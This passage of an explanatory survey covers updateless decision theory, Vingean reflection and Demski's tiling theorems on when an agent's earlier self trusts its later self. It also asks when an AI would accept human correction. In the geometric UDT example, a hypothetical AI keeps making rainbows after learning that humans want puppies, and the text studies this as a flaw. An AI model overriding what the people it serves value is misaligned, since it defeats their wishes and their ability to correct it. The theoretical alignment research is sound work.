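Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author known as SMK proposed a more selective approach in 2023. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference article that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes it as allowing some changes to the agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence. For example, the agent might revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked or changes its mind about how to choose priors, but it would not do so merely because a coin landed tails.

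Demski defends this with an example about AI. Suppose people want an AI to use UDT with the human prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and the wrong one would lead to disaster. If the AI can find out which is right, they will surely want it to do so and act on the answer. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

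Demski argues that an early self can think its later self's beliefs are more accurate than its own without knowing what they are, just as Alice can think this of Bob's beliefs. This is a response to the objection that an agent has to trust its own prior because that is its most accurate description of the world. The argument gives the early self a good reason to hand over some authority, but it doesn't settle how much, and an agent that revises its prior can still lose out if a predictor rewards agents that don't. Demski accepts this and hopes for a compromise in which the agent gets some of the benefits of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one world.

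*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, makes the compromise more precise. In its example, an AI does not know whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and thinks each equally likely. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Learning which they value and then making it has an expected utility of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected utility of 50, so a UDT agent chooses to learn what humans value.

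But suppose people who value puppies would also want them in the world where humans value rainbows, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making the right thing in each world is still worth 95. The UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

Demski proposes that the two hypotheses bargain. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it uses the Nash bargaining solution, picking the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the agent keeps to the fallback and makes what humans value.

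This protection makes the agent refuse to pay in the original mugging if "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, because paying gains it nothing under "tails". It would pay if Omega also offered a second game with the sides reversed, because it would then lose $10 and receive $100 under each hypothesis. It would also pay if a single hypothesis covered both results, so its choice depends heavily on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. Demski acknowledges a further weakness. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite ways, no policy can benefit both, and the method can no longer distinguish improvements for the other hypotheses from the fallback.

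A commenter objected that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world gets the puppies or rainbows, the AI should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if the 50–50 split described what people value, but not if people have one set of true values and are unsure what they are. Much of the dispute about the early self depends on this difference. Later evidence can't show that the early self's prior was mistaken if the prior expresses how much it cares about different worlds. But if the prior is an estimate, it can be wrong, and it is hard to see why a better-informed self should be bound by it forever.

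### Committing from now on

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) treats the prior as an estimate, and objects that an agent that is updateless about mathematics might follow a bad strategy forever because it once made a mathematical mistake. The essay's alternative is for the agent to make the commitments that evidential decision theory recommends given everything the agent knows now. The resulting agent is usually called "Son of EDT". It can prepare for muggings that it foresees, but it will not pay in a mugging that depends on a digit it already knew when it made its commitments.

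This still leaves the question of when to commit. An agent that can modify itself freely might do so as soon as it starts running, when it knows almost nothing. The essay suggests that the agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to modify itself. That would help, but it depends on how the agent is built.

*Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades* (March 2026) gives another reason not to leave everything to the early self. Updateless policy selection is the best way for an agent to exploit coordination that already exists between its possible selves, but it doesn't help the agent start coordinating with others it had never thought about. To do that, the later self may need to let a new computation, such as a contract it shares with them, influence its policy, even if this breaks some of the properties that make updatelessness attractive.

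## Can an agent prove that its later self deserves trust?

An early self that can't foresee its later self's decisions may still know what method the later self will use to make them. If that method is good enough, the early self has no reason to interfere, even if the later self knows much more mathematics. Theorists have been trying to turn this idea into theorems since at least 2013.

### Trust without prediction

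IBM's programmers couldn't predict which moves their chess computer Deep Blue would make against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The reference article *Vingean reflection* explains that they trusted it because they knew how it searched, much as the weak player trusts the strong chess program. Vingean reflection is reasoning of this kind about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict, especially a system much like oneself. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters smarter than their author. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on Vingean reflection, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the subject as part of the problem of keeping a self-improving AI aligned with human interests.

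Demski and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with the Vingean Principle, which says that a theorem about trust must allow for an early self that can't predict what its later self will do. Some otherwise attractive results don't meet this requirement. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) gives the example of reflective oracles, which let agents who reason with probabilities form hypotheses about themselves. These oracles rely on the assumption that a computation can look up the output of any computation, including its own, before that computation has finished. An agent with such an oracle could check its later decisions one by one, so its trust wouldn't show whether it could delegate to a self it can't predict.

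### The Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox

The first work on the problem used formal logic, which already had good tools for self-reference. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To build it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The agent knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety, so it still has to prove that if these axioms prove an action is safe, then the action is safe.

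Löb's theorem, which also keeps the agent off the bridge in Troll Bridge, blocks that step. The axioms can prove the statement about a particular action only if they already prove that the action is safe. The agent can therefore vouch only for actions that it could have approved itself, one at a time. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor in general the Löbian obstacle. The agent could give its successor weaker axioms, which its own axioms can prove reliable, but the successor would have to weaken them again for its own successor. An agent that starts with ten levels of axioms runs out after ten generations.

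The procrastination paradox shows how an agent can fail if it fully trusts its successor's proofs. Suppose an agent gets 1 if anyone ever presses a button and 0 otherwise, and it leaves the button alone on any day when it can prove that someone will press it later. Today's agent can reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it after that. Either way the button gets pressed, so today's agent leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

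Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can believe that its later judgements will usually be right without accepting each of them now. Armstrong did not prove that any agent would trust its later self, which Demski and colleagues set out to do. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the logical approach. To Demski, probabilistic results look strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions, and trying to prove every action safe seems a worse aim than proving things about the system as a whole.

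Probabilities don't remove every difficulty, though. In Troll Bridge, Löb's theorem still causes problems for an agent that uses probabilities, because its probabilities follow its proofs. Probabilities may not prevent procrastination either, since an agent that is 99% sure every day that someone will press the button later can still wait forever.

### When one calculation fixes everything

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that one moment of an agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it does not prefer to. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones to keep those properties. The two moments don't have to belong to the same agent, so Demski and colleagues also hope to clarify when people can trust an AI and when an AI would be content to let people correct it. They describe their results as "mathematical sketches".

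The model separates self-modifying actions from ordinary ones. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. Therefore, for every policy that involves self-modification, there is a policy with the same outward behavior that involves none.

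For the first theorem, Demski and colleagues assume that only this outward behavior affects the payoff. A world may give agents a lower payoff for walking east, because they can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption like this is necessary, since a world could otherwise lower agents' payoff just for staying as they are.

By Theorem 1, an agent using UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof is short. Any self-modifying policy has an outwardly identical policy without self-modification, and the two have the same expected utility. In the mugging with a coin, for example, rewiring oneself to pay after tails and simply paying after tails are both worth $45.

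Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single maximisation settles every decision, which leaves no second decision-maker to trust. Garrabrant had called this the easy case, in which the first self is in effect the only agent. The paper cites *Embedded Agency* but not Garrabrant's 2017 post, so the paper and the post are connected only by subject matter. Theorem 1 confirms that an agent able to plan everything at the start has no reason to change itself, but the difficulty in Garrabrant's post arises when the agent can't plan everything at the start.

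### Knowing only the rule

UDT 1.0 is a more promising model because it works out each response separately, while unsure what its other selves will do. It can also fail to coordinate with them, as in the game with the red and green buttons. If the agent expects to press red on its second try, it will press red on its first and get only $5. If it could press green and also modify itself to press green next time, it would get $10, so it would want to make that change.

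Theorem 2 rules out such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the actual action when the agent judges it separately. Under this assumption and the earlier fairness assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent's trust in itself comes from the assumption that it falls into no coordination traps, not from reasoning about how its later self decides. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

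Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions that give the agent's reasoning about itself more to do:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying oneself to take an action later is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then taking that action anyway.
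- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent thinks that "whichever later action belongs to the best pair of actions" is worth at least as much as the best pair it could name explicitly.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that its later action will be whatever the UDT 1.0 rule recommends, though it need not know which action that is.

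Now let m be a self-modification that would force the agent to do b later. The proof compares m with the agent's ordinary actions in six steps:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as pretending to do m now and doing b later.
2. Pretending is an ordinary action, so this is worth no more than the best ordinary action now with b later.
3. That is worth no more than the best ordinary action now with the best later action.
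4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, replacing the named later action with "whichever action belongs to the best pair" does not lower the value.
5. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this description with "whichever later action looks best by itself".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will choose its later action like this, so the description adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

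So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action, and the agent has no reason to prefer it. The result is Vingean because, from the fourth step on, the argument refers to the later choice only through the rule that produces it.

Action Coordination still rules out some coordination failures, but fewer than the condition in an older version of the proof, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix. The older condition requires that learning what the agent does in one situation never changes which action is best in another. The button game always violates this condition, because red is the best reply to red and green is the best reply to green. In that game, Action Coordination fails only if the agent is more than two thirds sure that its other self will press red.

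### How much faith the proof needs

Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that worries Demski and colleagues most. It concerns what a limited agent expects before it has found the best option, so it is more than the truism that the best option is best. Suppose a chess player thinks a move they have studied gives a 62% chance of winning, but puts the chance at only 55% for "whatever move I eventually choose" because they may not find a good one in time. The player would rather commit to the studied move now. To satisfy the assumption, the player must value the unknown choice at least as highly as the best move on the board, even if they have not yet considered that move.

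The agent must therefore either know exactly how good its later choice will be or overestimate it, before knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but it must estimate that action's value as well as if it could.

Allowing overestimates also makes the theorem weaker evidence that the later self deserves trust. The theorem shows that the agent will trust its later self, but an agent that overrates its future decisions can meet the condition as well as a wise one. The procrastinator, for instance, sees no need to bind itself to press the button tomorrow, because it already expects the full payoff.

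Another gap between the theorem and Garrabrant's problem is that every decision under UDT 1.0 maximises expected utility under the same prior. The later self may do a calculation that the early self hasn't done, but the theorem doesn't describe how the agent's beliefs about mathematics improve. The theorem also relies on probabilities that can refer to themselves, since the agent forms expectations about choices that depend on its own expectations. A 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and co-authors handles such probabilities without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

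Demski and colleagues expect future theorems to allow much larger self-modifications, though probably not all of them. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any finite time some of its consequences are still to come.

### A later choice is a different choice

Before these theorems appeared, Demski noted in the 2024 essay about Lizard World that nobody had proved that UDT tiles. In the comments, a reader argued that it probably doesn't, because a later decision may correlate with different things than an earlier commitment to the same action. The reader gave the example of a human who decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a superintelligence that uses a Jupiter-sized computer to decide about the same action a thousand years later. The human's decision probably correlates mostly with those of other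 humans and evolved species, while the superintelligence's correlates mostly with those of other superintelligences.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for a lone defector. Suppose the later self will play against a distant superintelligence that makes the same choice 90% of the time. For the later self, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so it cooperates.

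The early self foresees this, so it expects the other player to cooperate with a probability of about 90%. But if its own decision has no correlation with the other player's, then forcing its later self to defect is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The early self prefers this to letting its later self choose, which is worth 1.8.

Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is under what conditions an agent tiles. One could rule out the counterexample by assuming that an action has the same correlations whether the agent chooses it later or commits to it earlier. Demski agreed that this is a big assumption but thought one should expect to need an assumption of this sort. In Demski's view, committing and deciding later differ in how the agent computes its policy, and a fair environment responds only to the policy itself. The reader accepted that the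 assumption would be enough but didn't want to rely on it in practice.

Theorem 3 makes an assumption of this kind through Fine-Grained Fairness, which gives a forced action and a freely chosen one the same expected utility. The assumption is reasonable when the two selves are nearly the same, but it becomes harder to believe as the later self grows more capable, which is the situation Garrabrant's post describes. Demski added that it would count as a success if UDT failed to tile without the assumption but still chose its successor sensibly.

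### A description too long to price

Extending the theorems to mathematical uncertainty requires defining what the agent observes when it thinks. A coin lands heads or tails, but an hour of mathematics changes many beliefs at once, and not all of the changes are newly proved statements. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to each list of beliefs the agent might have.

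UDT needs a probability for each of these lists, and a logical inductor can't supply one. On any given day, its market assigns prices to only finitely many statements. A statement that lists all the prices has to quote every one of those statements, so it is longer than any of them and has no price itself. The early self therefore has no probabilities for the states of mind it is supposed to plan for. Policy selection avoids this problem because its early self only has to evaluate a short list of programs.

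Sam Eisenstat proposed a repair called Bayesian Logical Induction, which Demski and colleagues describe from unpublished work. It uses the fact that one can assign any probabilities to the very long statements without spoiling the properties that make something a logical inductor. Eisenstat chooses them to satisfy two main conditions:

- If the agent learned that tomorrow's price list is Q, its probability for any statement would become the price in Q.
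- Today's probability for a statement equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each price list is.

Prices are continuous, so the construction also rounds them to keep the number of possible price lists finite. Under these conditions, each day's change of prices becomes an ordinary update on observing the new price list.

Suppose an agent will work out a certain digit of pi tomorrow. The price of the sentence "The digit is odd" is 50 cents today and will be either $1 or nothing tomorrow. Today's price equals the expected price tomorrow if the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. These are the same odds as in the original mugging, and the early self can now plan for the later self's knowledge of the digit as a possible observation.

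The conditions also permit much worse probabilities. The agent could be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, since the average of a single price of 50 cents is 50 cents. Learning the digit would then have probability zero, and the early self would give no weight to the case where its later self knows that the digit is odd. The market's ordinary prices probably reflect an expectation of change, but the construction doesn't make the probabilities of the long statements agree with those prices.

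UDT also has to estimate what would happen if it responded to a price list in a particular way, such as by handing over $10 on learning that the digit is odd. Eisenstat's conditions don't ensure that these estimates are sensible. Demski and colleagues suggest adding two more. One would make the expected value of a sum equal the sum of the expected values. The other, which Martín Soto proposed, would make an agent that believes a general law also believe its individual cases, even when they are extremely long to write out. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would be enough for a form of UDT 1.0 that can handle mathematical uncertainty. Soto and Demski had earlier defined a version of UDT for this setting, but it was not very good and led to no tiling theorem. Eisenstat also has a tiling result, which *Seeking Collaborators* describes as limited, for a decision theory that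 uses logical induction.

### Newer results

Demski's first tiling paper treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. The second, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), is described in Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026). It assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that the agent estimates. A robot may damage its circuits by spilling coffee as well as with a soldering iron. Demski calls the second paper "an incremental improvement".

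In the same update, Demski hopes that Eisenstat's work on how concepts form will help describe agents whose basic concepts change. A mathematical theory of trust would need something like this to cover cases where the later self thinks in concepts that the early self doesn't yet have.

An unsigned technical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the most troublesome assumption in Theorem 3 by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to ε. Since the proof uses the assumption only once, the error does not grow, and no self-modification can look more than ε better than the best ordinary action. This part is easy to check against the original proof.

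The note also argues that the error averages out to zero if the agent repeatedly faces similar decisions and learns from the results. This requires either further assumptions about how its choices in different situations relate, or a commitment to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. The agent can learn what a modification is worth by trying a harmless counterpart of it.

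An average error of zero is a weak guarantee for decisions of this kind. An agent could make a serious mistake at its first, tenth, hundredth and thousandth decisions, and so on, and its average error would still fall to zero. It would make only seven such mistakes in its first million decisions, but if one of them was to replace its own way of deciding, the agent might not get the chance to learn from it. The argument from exploration also assumes that each combination of actions keeps the same average payoff. This assumption fails in Troll Bridge, where the result of crossing depends on whether the agent was exploring.

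In the note's proofs, the agent values its modified and unmodified successors using one logical inductor's prices on the same day. A successor that reasons with its own inductor would have a second set of prices, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lists that case as an open question.
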